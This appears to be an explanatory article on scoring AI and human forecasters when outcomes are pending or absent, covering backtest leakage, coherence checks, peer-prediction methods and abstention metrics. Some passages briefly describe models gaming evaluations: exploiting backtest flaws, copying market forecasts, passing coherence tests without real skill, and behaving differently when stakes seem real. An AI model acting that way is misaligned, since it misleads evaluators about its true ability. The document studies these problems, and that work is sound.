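| | Forecaster who says 30% | Forecaster who says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error today (10 questions) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Brier score today | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Calibration error in 2035 (100 questions) | 0 | 0.60 |
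| Brier score in 2035 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The scores become correct only when the deadline passes and 70 questions resolve no at once. Collecting more data before then doesn't gradually correct them. If 29 events have happened by late 2034, the scores will be the same as today's, even though nearly three times as many questions will have resolved.

The ten resolved questions show that at least 10% of the events will happen, so a forecaster who gave every event a 5% chance was too low. The final share of events that happen could still be anywhere from 10% to 100%, so the calibration error of the forecaster who said 30% could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70.

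The direction of the bias depends on the wording. A question about whether a leader will stay in office until 2035 can resolve no at any time but can't resolve yes before 2035. Until then, a forecaster who correctly gives such questions a 70% chance will look overconfident.

Forecasting sites routinely produce records that contain only yes answers. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, questions about events "before" a date generally close as soon as the event happens, while questions about a situation "as of" a date stay open until then. Only the first kind causes this problem. Metaculus gives forecasters points only up to the moment a question closes, so an event in 2027 earns them less than the same event in 2034. This preserves the incentive to forecast honestly over the question's whole life, but a total calculated before the deadline still contains only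 yes answers.

The remedy is to select questions by deadline instead of by whether they have resolved. An evaluator who includes every question due by the end of 2026, and none due later, gets the yes and no answers in their true proportions.

### Questions chosen after the fact

Researchers who don't want to wait for questions to resolve often use backtesting. They ask a model about events that happened after its training data ended, so the evaluator knows the answers but the model supposedly doesn't. Backtesting brings back the early-resolution trap, because the test usually includes only questions that have already resolved.

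Paleka and colleagues found that some questions in published test sets can be answered just by knowing when they resolved. One set contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could be in the set only if the answer was yes, because a "no" could not resolve until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way, and in a second set at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

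If all the early questions resolved yes and were spread evenly over the forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's 30% events would appear to happen 33% of the time in the first set and 37% in the second. A forecaster who takes the questions at face value would therefore look modestly underconfident. A model that detects it is in a backtest can use the same flaw to look better at forecasting than it is. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveler couldn't yet know how to grade the reply.

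Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the evaluator could by now have confirmed every possible answer. None of the 100 questions about 2035 would qualify today. The rule also shrinks already small test sets and favors short-term questions.

Writing the questions afterwards, from news articles, creates a different bias because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such data set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so a forecaster can guess the answer from the question alone. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59%, much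 closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

Questions written from news articles also miss events that nobody reported. If a company closed in early 2025, a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have made a forecast of its autumn 2025 revenue, which turned out to be zero. Someone writing questions from 2025 news would be unlikely to ask about that revenue.

Backtests can also leak the outcome. Models that search the web usually have a date filter to hide later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues) found that Google's filter let through major later information for 71% of questions, and the answer itself for 41%. One model had a Brier score of 0.10 with the leaked pages and 0.24 without them, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to every question.

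### Outcomes supplied by machine

A better approach is to write many questions in advance and wait until all the deadlines have passed. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, did this with AI agents that search the web. In autumn 2025 the agents turned news stories and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. After filtering and removing duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, with deadlines up to December 31.

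The team resolved the questions in January 2026, after every deadline had passed, so the early-resolution problem didn't arise. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. In total, 436 questions resolved yes, 1,058 resolved no and 5 were void.

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. The machine had made four errors, two of them plain mistakes between yes and no. The other two were questions that should have been void. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate:

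- Wrong resolutions: 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%)
- Questions that should be void: 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus

At an overall void rate of 3.9%, about 58 of the 1,499 questions should be void, but the machine voided only five. It silently defaulted to yes or no on the other 53 or so, mostly because of how one model behaved. All five voids came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have voided none.

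The default probably leans toward no. To confirm that something obscure didn't happen, an agent has to search official databases, which many agents can't operate. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would sanction at least five people or organizations linked to Venezuela because they treated a lack of search results as proof that it hadn't happened.

This matters for calibration because the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the questions resolved yes. Removing the 53 questions that were recorded as no but should have been voided would raise the yes rate by only about one point, to 30%, so the models' forecasts would still be too high on average.

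The errors are also unlikely to have changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149. The errors could produce that gap only if the two models' forecasts on the wrongly resolved questions differed by about 15 percentage points on average and nearly every error favored Gemini.

Extreme forecasts are more sensitive to wrongly recorded answers. Suppose 2% of yes and no answers are swapped at random. An event with a true probability of 30% will appear to happen 30.8% of the time, which hardly matters. But an event with a true probability of 1% will appear to happen 3% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to underestimate rare events by a factor of three.

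Paleka and colleagues work out the consequences for the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It punishes confident mistakes very heavily. If a share η of the answers are swapped and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who knows every true probability can improve the score by never going below this threshold, or above 1 minus it:

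- Threshold = 2η / (1 + 2η)

For η = 2%, the threshold is 3.8%. If an event has a 1% chance, the forecaster scores better by reporting 3.8% than by honestly reporting 1%.

Automatic checks also limit which questions get asked. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, and up to 55 for the hardest. Under a 2024 version of its guidelines, Metaculus rejects questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are especially important. A calibration record built under either policy mostly covers questions whose answers are easy to look up.

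### Pending questions on ForecastBench

In ForecastBench's dataset questions, forecasters predict how a figure, such as a stock price, will compare on a fixed date with its present value. Most of these questions avoid the early-resolution trap because yes and no become known on the same day. The dates run from one week to ten years ahead, a range that *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) still reports. For forecasts made in July 2024, five of the eight dates have passed, the latest one year after the forecast, so the results can't yet be used to measure calibration over three, five or ten years.

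Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and can stay open for years. In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast on an unresolved question by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, then replaced this with the true Brier score once the question resolved. They reasoned that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as resolution gets closer.

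This substitute measures agreement with the crowd, which can rank forecasters differently from accuracy. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 40% chance when its real probability is 80%:

| | Forecaster who says 80% | Forecaster who copies the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Score while pending | 0.16 | 0 |
| Expected score after resolution | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The copier has a perfect score of 0 until the question resolves, and then has twice the other forecaster's expected loss. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability would expect a score of 0.16 on this question. An average over pending and resolved questions therefore mixes two scales, and a forecaster with more pending questions may look better for that reason alone.

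Some of ForecastBench's prompts include the market's forecast, and models do copy it. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's answers and the market's forecasts. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the market's exact figure. It also had the best score of any model on market questions, which Bastani and colleagues say is little evidence of its underlying ability.

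The benchmark seems to have since stopped counting pending market questions. In August 2026, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus reproduced the published market score of the superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) using only resolved questions (*The Copier Line*, 2026). Of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved after two years.

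ForecastBench now adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's on each market question. This reduces the bias from early resolution, because an early yes also raises the market's error, but doesn't remove it. In the example of 100 events, suppose the market's probability is 30%, which is correct, and a forecaster's is 50%. On the ten events that have happened, the forecaster beats the market by 0.24 per question (0.25 against 0.49). Over all 100 events, the forecaster loses by 0.04 per question (0.25 against 0.21).

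The published number can also move after a forecaster has stopped forecasting. ForecastBench converts the adjusted score into an index:

- Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)), where C is the market's average squared error over the resolved questions

As more questions resolved between April and August 2026, C rose by 37%. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were the same and their adjusted score stayed at about −0.017. Comparing the April figure for people with an August figure for an AI system would therefore misstate the gap between them by nearly five points because of the formula.

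Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mainly dataset questions and those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the figures for the July 2024 questions support its point about horizons.

### When the answer is a spread of opinion

Evaluators also use calibration outside forecasting, to check whether a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. For each item, the "outcome" is whether the classifier chose the correct label. If people disagree about the label, evaluators usually take the majority's choice as correct, as they do for disputed prompts in refusal tests.

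*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that calibration error is misleading when people disagree about the right label. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose label A for a text and 40 choose label B. A model that predicts human opinion perfectly will give A a probability of 60%, and it counts as right because A is the majority label. The same happens on every text with a 60–40 split, so the model is right 100% of the time when it is 60% confident. By the usual formula, it is underconfident by 40 points.

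They tested this on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They compared RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with an "oracle" that simply reports the shares of the human votes:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, adjusted | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
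| Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from human opinion | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst calibration error of the three, although its probabilities match the votes exactly. The middle column shows RoBERTa after temperature scaling, a standard method that makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by a single factor. Scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error but brought it only slightly closer to human opinion. It also reduced the number of texts on which RoBERTa matched people almost exactly.

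Baan and colleagues prefer the distance in the last row, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. If people's votes split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels and the model's probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, the distance is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05)/2, or 0.20. Baan and colleagues also propose comparing how undecided the model and the people are, and checking whether both rank the labels in the same order. All of these measures need many votes per item, which few data sets have.

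The ordinary calibration error can be defended here if we specify which event the probability refers to. If the event is "most people will choose A", a model with access to the 60–40 split should assign it a probability near 100%, so 60% is underconfident. The oracle's 60% is the right probability that a randomly chosen person will choose A. It is a mistake to score a probability for one of these events against the outcome of the other.

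This suggests a fix that needs less labeling than collecting 100 votes. An evaluator can score each text against one randomly chosen rater's label instead of the majority label. On the texts with a 60–40 split, that rater will choose A about 60% of the time, so the oracle will be measured as calibrated. The method needs many texts because one vote gives little information about any one of them. Unlike the distance measure, it can't identify which texts a model misjudges opinion on.

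Sixty-one raters called the chatbot conversation about the lynching tree unsafe, and 35 called it safe. A safety classifier that gives it a 64% probability of being unsafe matches the split among raters who took a side. If the classifier were scored against the majority label instead, it would get a better score by giving 99%.

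## Judging forecasts when no outcome will arrive

Without an outcome, the Brier score and the calibration error are undefined. Evaluators can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, compare them with other people's forecasts, or score the part of a long-term forecast whose outcome is already known. None of these directly measures accuracy on what remains unresolved, so each is useful only to the extent that it correlates with that accuracy.

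### Probabilities that contradict each other

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. For any events A and B, for example, the probability of "A or B" must be at least as high as both P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum.

Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

- An American crew lands on Mars before 2040 (A): 40%
- A Chinese crew lands on Mars before 2040 (B): 30%
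- At least one of the two does (A or B): 80%

The last figure should be at most 70%. To see what the contradiction costs, treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor buys tickets on A and B from the forecaster for 70 cents, and sells the forecaster a ticket on "A or B" for 80 cents. The bettor is 10 cents ahead before anyone launches a rocket:

| Who lands | Bettor collects on A and B | Bettor pays on "A or B" | Bettor's profit |
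|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Americans only | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Chinese only | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Both | $2 | $1 | $1.10 |

A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. The bets above involve three $1 tickets, so the measure is 10/3, or about 3.3, cents per dollar. This measure also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent. Here, each probability has to move by 3.3 percentage points, to 43.3%, 33.3% and 76.7%.

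This adjustment reduces the total squared error of the three forecasts whatever happens, so an evaluator can know today that the adjusted set is better. If only the Americans land, the error falls from 0.490 to 0.487, and if both crews land, it falls from 0.89 to 0.82. But the improvement is less than 1% unless both crews land, because the contradiction shows that at least one number is wrong but not which one. If the chance of any landing is really 5%, the adjusted forecasts are still very inaccurate.

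### How well coherence predicts accuracy

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested two early OpenAI models on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
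| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall, and sports records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was better on every rule, but only slightly on the last one, which involves conditional probabilities. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut its violations of the first rule to 2.9%, but its violations on reworded questions rose to 17.3%. Making a model more coherent in one respect evidently doesn't make it more coherent in others. Training a small forecasting model had a similar effect in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). Violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75%, while violations of the rule for opposites rose by 46%.

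To find out whether coherence says anything about accuracy, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used questions that did resolve. They tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten rules and compared the violations with the Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate:

| What they compared with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
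|---|---|---|
| Violations of P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Violations of the limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Violations of all ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The rule that the Mars forecasts broke was nearly useless for predicting accuracy. The rule for conditional probabilities predicted it very well, perhaps because that rule is harder to satisfy by accident. All ten rules together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did, so much of the correlation between following the rules and being accurate may come from better models being better at everything.

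Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship on a narrower task. They gave 15 recent models a stock's past 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events the next day, such as a large fall. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by coherence and by Brier score gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.91). The outcomes may have been in some models' training data, which could affect their Brier scores.

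The same test works on questions without outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, and nobody will be able to score the ten-year forecasts until 2035. The model's incoherence was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times as high as its incoherence about the next day's return.

But the result depends heavily on how an evaluator asks. Some irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. Asking about all 14 events in one session almost eliminated the incoherence. A model with all its answers in context can make them add up through arithmetic, without any knowledge of the stock.

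Making forecasts coherent is also a different task from making them accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, took a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to ForecastBench questions, generated related questions, and tried several ways of removing the contradictions:

| Correction | Contradictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent set | Down 100% | 2.8% better |
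| Use a language model without special training | Down 100% | 4.0% worse |
| Use a model trained to reconcile the forecasts | Down more than 80% | 9.3% better |

Two of these methods produced perfectly coherent forecasts, and one of those was less accurate than the incoherent original. The trained model did best because its input included the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%, about the same as the mechanical correction's.

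### Predicting other forecasters

Coherence tests examine one forecaster at a time. Several forecasters who answer the same question can also serve as a check on each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple way of doing this:

1. Assign forecasters to groups at random.
2. Collect everyone's forecasts and take the median of each group.
3. Reward each group according to how close its median is to another group's median.

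Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this could produce honest forecasts. If every group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to choose. The argument depends on the groups having similar information and not agreeing on an easier answer, such as 50% for everything.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how closely they predict another group's forecast, works even for human extinction. Scores based on outcomes always favor 0% on that question, because they can only be calculated if humanity survives. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who says 0% loses points as soon as the other group says 5%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for this reason.

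In the main experiment, 1,284 online participants each made ten forecasts. Some earned rewards for accuracy, some for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters, and some had no such incentive. Karger and colleagues found that the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

This is encouraging, but Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that it doesn't quite test the method. The participants were predicting the forecasts of experts whom they had good reason to trust and who were scored on outcomes. Two groups of equals predicting each other's forecasts might behave differently. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody can observe deaths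 under policies that governments didn't adopt, so the study doesn't show whether either team was right.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Rewarding people for agreeing with each other gives them a reason to hide what only they know. In Lehmann's example, people label a photograph of a lynx. Someone who recognizes it as an Iberian lynx will do better by writing "lynx", because their partner is unlikely to know the species.

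The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to remove this incentive. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The answer then earns:

- Score = ln(share of people who gave this answer / share that people predicted would give it)

One part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose experts say whether a treaty will still be in force in 2060. They predict on average that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Answering "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and answering "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, so the minority scores higher. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of each answer's share.

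People can expect to score best by answering honestly if they treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who believes the treaty will last should expect more "yes" answers than the group as a whole expects, and so should expect "yes" to score well. The proof assumes that the group is large, that its members started with the same beliefs, and that everyone else answers honestly. The method also only works with answers in categories, so it can't directly elicit a probability such as 37%.

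In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers tell participants that honesty will maximize their reward but don't explain the formula, so they test the effect of that claim rather than of the formula. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method", and it works well. In one experiment, people who actually had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. When people answering hypothetically were told that honesty would maximize their reward, the figure was 47%. The result would presumably have been the same with a different formula or no formula at all.

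There is less evidence for the formula itself. In one experiment that omitted the promise, people who saw their scores after each question gradually became more accurate. But Lehmann also describes a study of long-term energy prices in which experts who predicted a rise of 11% to 25% or of more than 50% scored well. Those who predicted 26% to 50% got a negative score, although no plausible view of the future makes that answer worse than both the lower and higher ones.

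### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays people according to its own final forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else gets:

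- Payment = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Here q is the forecaster's probability, q₀ is the previous forecaster's, and r is the market's final probability. Suppose a forecaster raises the probability from 50% to 70%. They earn 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and lose 0.17 if it closes at 40%.

The final forecast stands in for the truth because the final forecaster has seen the most information. Earlier forecasters, whose payments depend on that forecast, might exaggerate to pull it in their direction. To limit this, the last several forecasters receive a flat fee instead. If they bring enough information of their own, any one earlier exaggeration has little effect on the final forecast.

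Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each forecaster's best strategy as long as the others are honest. Their proof rests on five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment, and know this about each other.
- They had the same beliefs before each received some private information.
- Different private information always leads to different forecasts.
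- Given the true answer, each person's information is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's information is at least slightly useful, and nobody's is close to decisive.

One clear advantage of the design over simple agreement is that if everyone lazily repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on the one before, so every payment based on the final forecast is zero.

The experiments that Lehmann reviews tested simpler markets, which pay out at their closing price. In one experiment, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But so few participants passed a comprehension check that many may not have noticed the difference between the two kinds of market. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

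### When everyone makes the same mistake

The obvious objection to all three methods is that they reward shared errors. If every forecaster relies on the same faulty report, their forecasts will agree, and reciprocal scoring will pay them well. Someone who knows the report is faulty will lose money by saying so.

Each method partly addresses this objection. Reciprocal scoring can use a reference group with a good record on questions that did resolve, as in the main experiment. The truth serum can reward a dissenting minority if that minority is larger than people expected. In a self-resolving market, later forecasters can see a dissenting forecast and change their minds. With any of these methods, the organizer can also keep some chance of checking the answer. Lehmann notes that even a small probability of later being scored against the truth gives forecasters a reason to be honest. For example,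 an organizer who wants beliefs about whether ten studies will replicate might rerun only one.

These replies help when someone has better information or when the truth might become known. Otherwise the objection holds, because if the forecasters would make the same forecasts whether or not the report was faulty, a rule based only on those forecasts must give them the same rewards in both cases.

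Deliberate coordination is another problem. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people repeatedly played a simple game under peer prediction, a relative of the truth serum. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than honest ones, and were less truthful than people paid a flat fee.

Language models might agree without coordinating. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. A group of copies of one model would therefore agree almost perfectly on that model's mistakes. The assumption of independent information is also doubtful for different models, because they learn from much of the same text.

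### Scoring the part that time has settled

A long-range forecast sometimes contains shorter ones that have already resolved. Suppose two forecasters predict when a certain technology will first be in commercial use:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 40% | 10% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 50% | 10% |
| 2040 or later, or never | 10% | 80% |

Forecaster A gave a 60% chance that the technology would not arrive before 2030, and B gave 90%. If it doesn't, the outcome in the first row is ruled out for both. Under the logarithmic score, where 0 is perfect, the settled part of the forecast then scores ln(0.60), or −0.51, for A and ln(0.90), or −0.11, for B.

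The final score will be the settled part plus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the eventual answer, given that the event hadn't happened by 2030. The second term can't be positive, so A's final score can be no better than −0.51 and B's no better than −0.11, regardless of anyone else's opinion.

These scores don't show which forecaster is better, though. If the technology arrives in 2035, A's final score will be ln(0.50), or −0.69, and B's will be ln(0.10), or −2.30. Until it arrives, a forecaster who says "never" has a perfect score of 0. The settled part of the score is a fair measure for one question, whether the technology would arrive before 2030. Using it to judge the rest of the forecast assumes that people who are good at forecasting the near future are also good at forecasting the distant future.

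Evaluators can also use Full Accuracy Scoring, a method Lehmann describes that scores a forecaster's resolved forecasts against the outcomes and unresolved ones against a consensus of forecasters. In two past forecasting tournaments, the combined scores predicted people's eventual accuracy better than scores from resolved forecasts alone, especially early on, when few questions had resolved. But the consensus scores were very informative in one tournament and barely informative in the other. Nobody has explained why, so organizers can't know in advance how informative the consensus scores will be in a new tournament.

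### Tests from stated-preference economics

Coherence tests use only the rules of probability, but other tests also use knowledge of the subject. Economists have long used such tests in stated-preference surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. Economists can't compare the answers with a true value, so they check whether the answers vary with the factors that should affect them.

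Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, propose judging language models in the same way. They gave six models a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a cleanup at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000, and gave ten separate votes at every price. Economic theory makes several predictions about good advice:

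- Support should fall as the tax rises.
- A larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it includes.
- Richer households should be willing to pay more.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the first test. It voted yes every time when advising a household with an income of $75,000, even at a price of $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models.

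Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, two models in between, made a subtler mistake. In five of eight comparisons, they valued cleaning up the whole region less than cleaning up the local area inside it. An evaluator can call this an error without knowing what either cleanup is worth.

The two newest models passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score, but their values were about four and six times as high as those of the people in the original survey. This gap doesn't show that the models were wrong, because people's answers aren't the truth either. But the tests restrict the answer very little, since a model that multiplied every value by five would still pass. Some comparisons were also too easy, because support often stayed above half up to $3,000, and the cost at which it would fall to half remained unknown.

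Alexander and Kling list three ideas from survey research that don't carry over to models directly:

- Criterion validity compares what people say they would pay with what they do pay. A model never pays, so the nearest equivalent is whether its advice matches what it does when it acts.
- Incentive compatibility means that the question format rewards honest answers. A model has nothing at stake, but its setup may reward telling users what they want to hear.
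- Consequentiality means that respondents believe the survey will affect a real decision. For a model, the corresponding question is whether it behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real.

The demonstration tested none of these. They matter for forecasts too, because a model might give one probability in a test and act on another.

### A coherent forecaster with no track record

Suppose an event in 2060 has a 90% chance of happening. One forecaster gives 90% to the event and 10% to its not happening. Another gives 50% to each, and a third gives 10% and 90%. All three forecasts are coherent, so a bettor can't guarantee a profit against any of them, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.73.

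A wider range of questions would catch a forecaster who says 50% to everything. That forecaster would give 50% to A, to B if A happens, and to "A and B", but by the rule for conditional probabilities, "A and B" should get 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. No number of questions would catch a forecaster who is certain of one detailed story about the future and answers everything accordingly, because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, that forecaster is perfectly coherent however absurd the story is.

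Nobody can improve a coherent set of forecasts by arithmetic alone, as with the Mars forecasts, because any change that helps in one possible future hurts in another. Someone who relies on the forecasts for several decisions also won't get contradictory advice. But coherence doesn't show that a forecaster has the knowledge of the world needed to do better than the 50% forecaster.

Coherence correlates with accuracy, which is a reason to expect some knowledge from a coherent model. But the correlations come from ordinary models, which mostly became coherent as a side effect of becoming more capable. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, and it became more coherent on the rules they targeted without becoming reliably more accurate. They warn that a model trained to be coherent could likewise learn to pass the tests without forecasting better. A low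 incoherence score is therefore moderate evidence of skill in a model that nobody trained for coherence, and much weaker evidence if the developer used the score as a target.

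## Rates computed only over the cases a model leaves in

Whether a forecast ever gets an outcome depends on events in the world, but for some other metrics, the model under test determines which cases count. Precision is one such metric, because its denominator is the number of alarms the classifier raises. Two others are how often a model is right when it chooses to answer and how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

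### Accuracy among attempted questions

Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 factual questions and may reply that they don't know:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Right answers | 600 | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | 60% | 100% | 0/0 |

Model B has the highest accuracy among attempted questions, but it rarely answers. Its five correct answers out of five are also weak evidence, because a model that was right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about 5% of the time. Model C's accuracy among attempted questions is undefined because it attempted none.

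OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 test of 4,326 short factual questions, combined the two kinds of accuracy. Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They then took the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which they called the F-score. It simplifies to:

- F-score = 2 × right answers / (questions attempted + all questions)

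Model A scores 60% and model B scores 1%, which is a more sensible ranking. Model C scores 0 by this formula, but its harmonic mean is undefined because one of the two values it combines is undefined.

The F-score still rewards guessing. An extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. This threshold is lower for models with lower scores. A model with an F-score of 60% gains from guessing when its chance of being right is above 30%, while a model with an F-score of 20% gains when its chance is above 10%.

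Two of the models that Wei and colleagues tested show how much the choice of metric matters:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| Wrong | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Not attempted | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| F-score | 38.4% | 35.0% |
| Right minus wrong | −22.6 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o gave more right answers, but a larger share of the answers Claude gave were right. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, but subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones puts Claude ahead.

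Among later tests, Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, kept the F-score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, instead adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right. The denominator of this rate also depends on the model. Model A's rate would be 400/400, or 100%, and a model that answered every question correctly would get 0/0.

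### A price for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess partly because most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess can only help. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in the instructions, and scoring each question as follows:

- Right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
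- Wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

- p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

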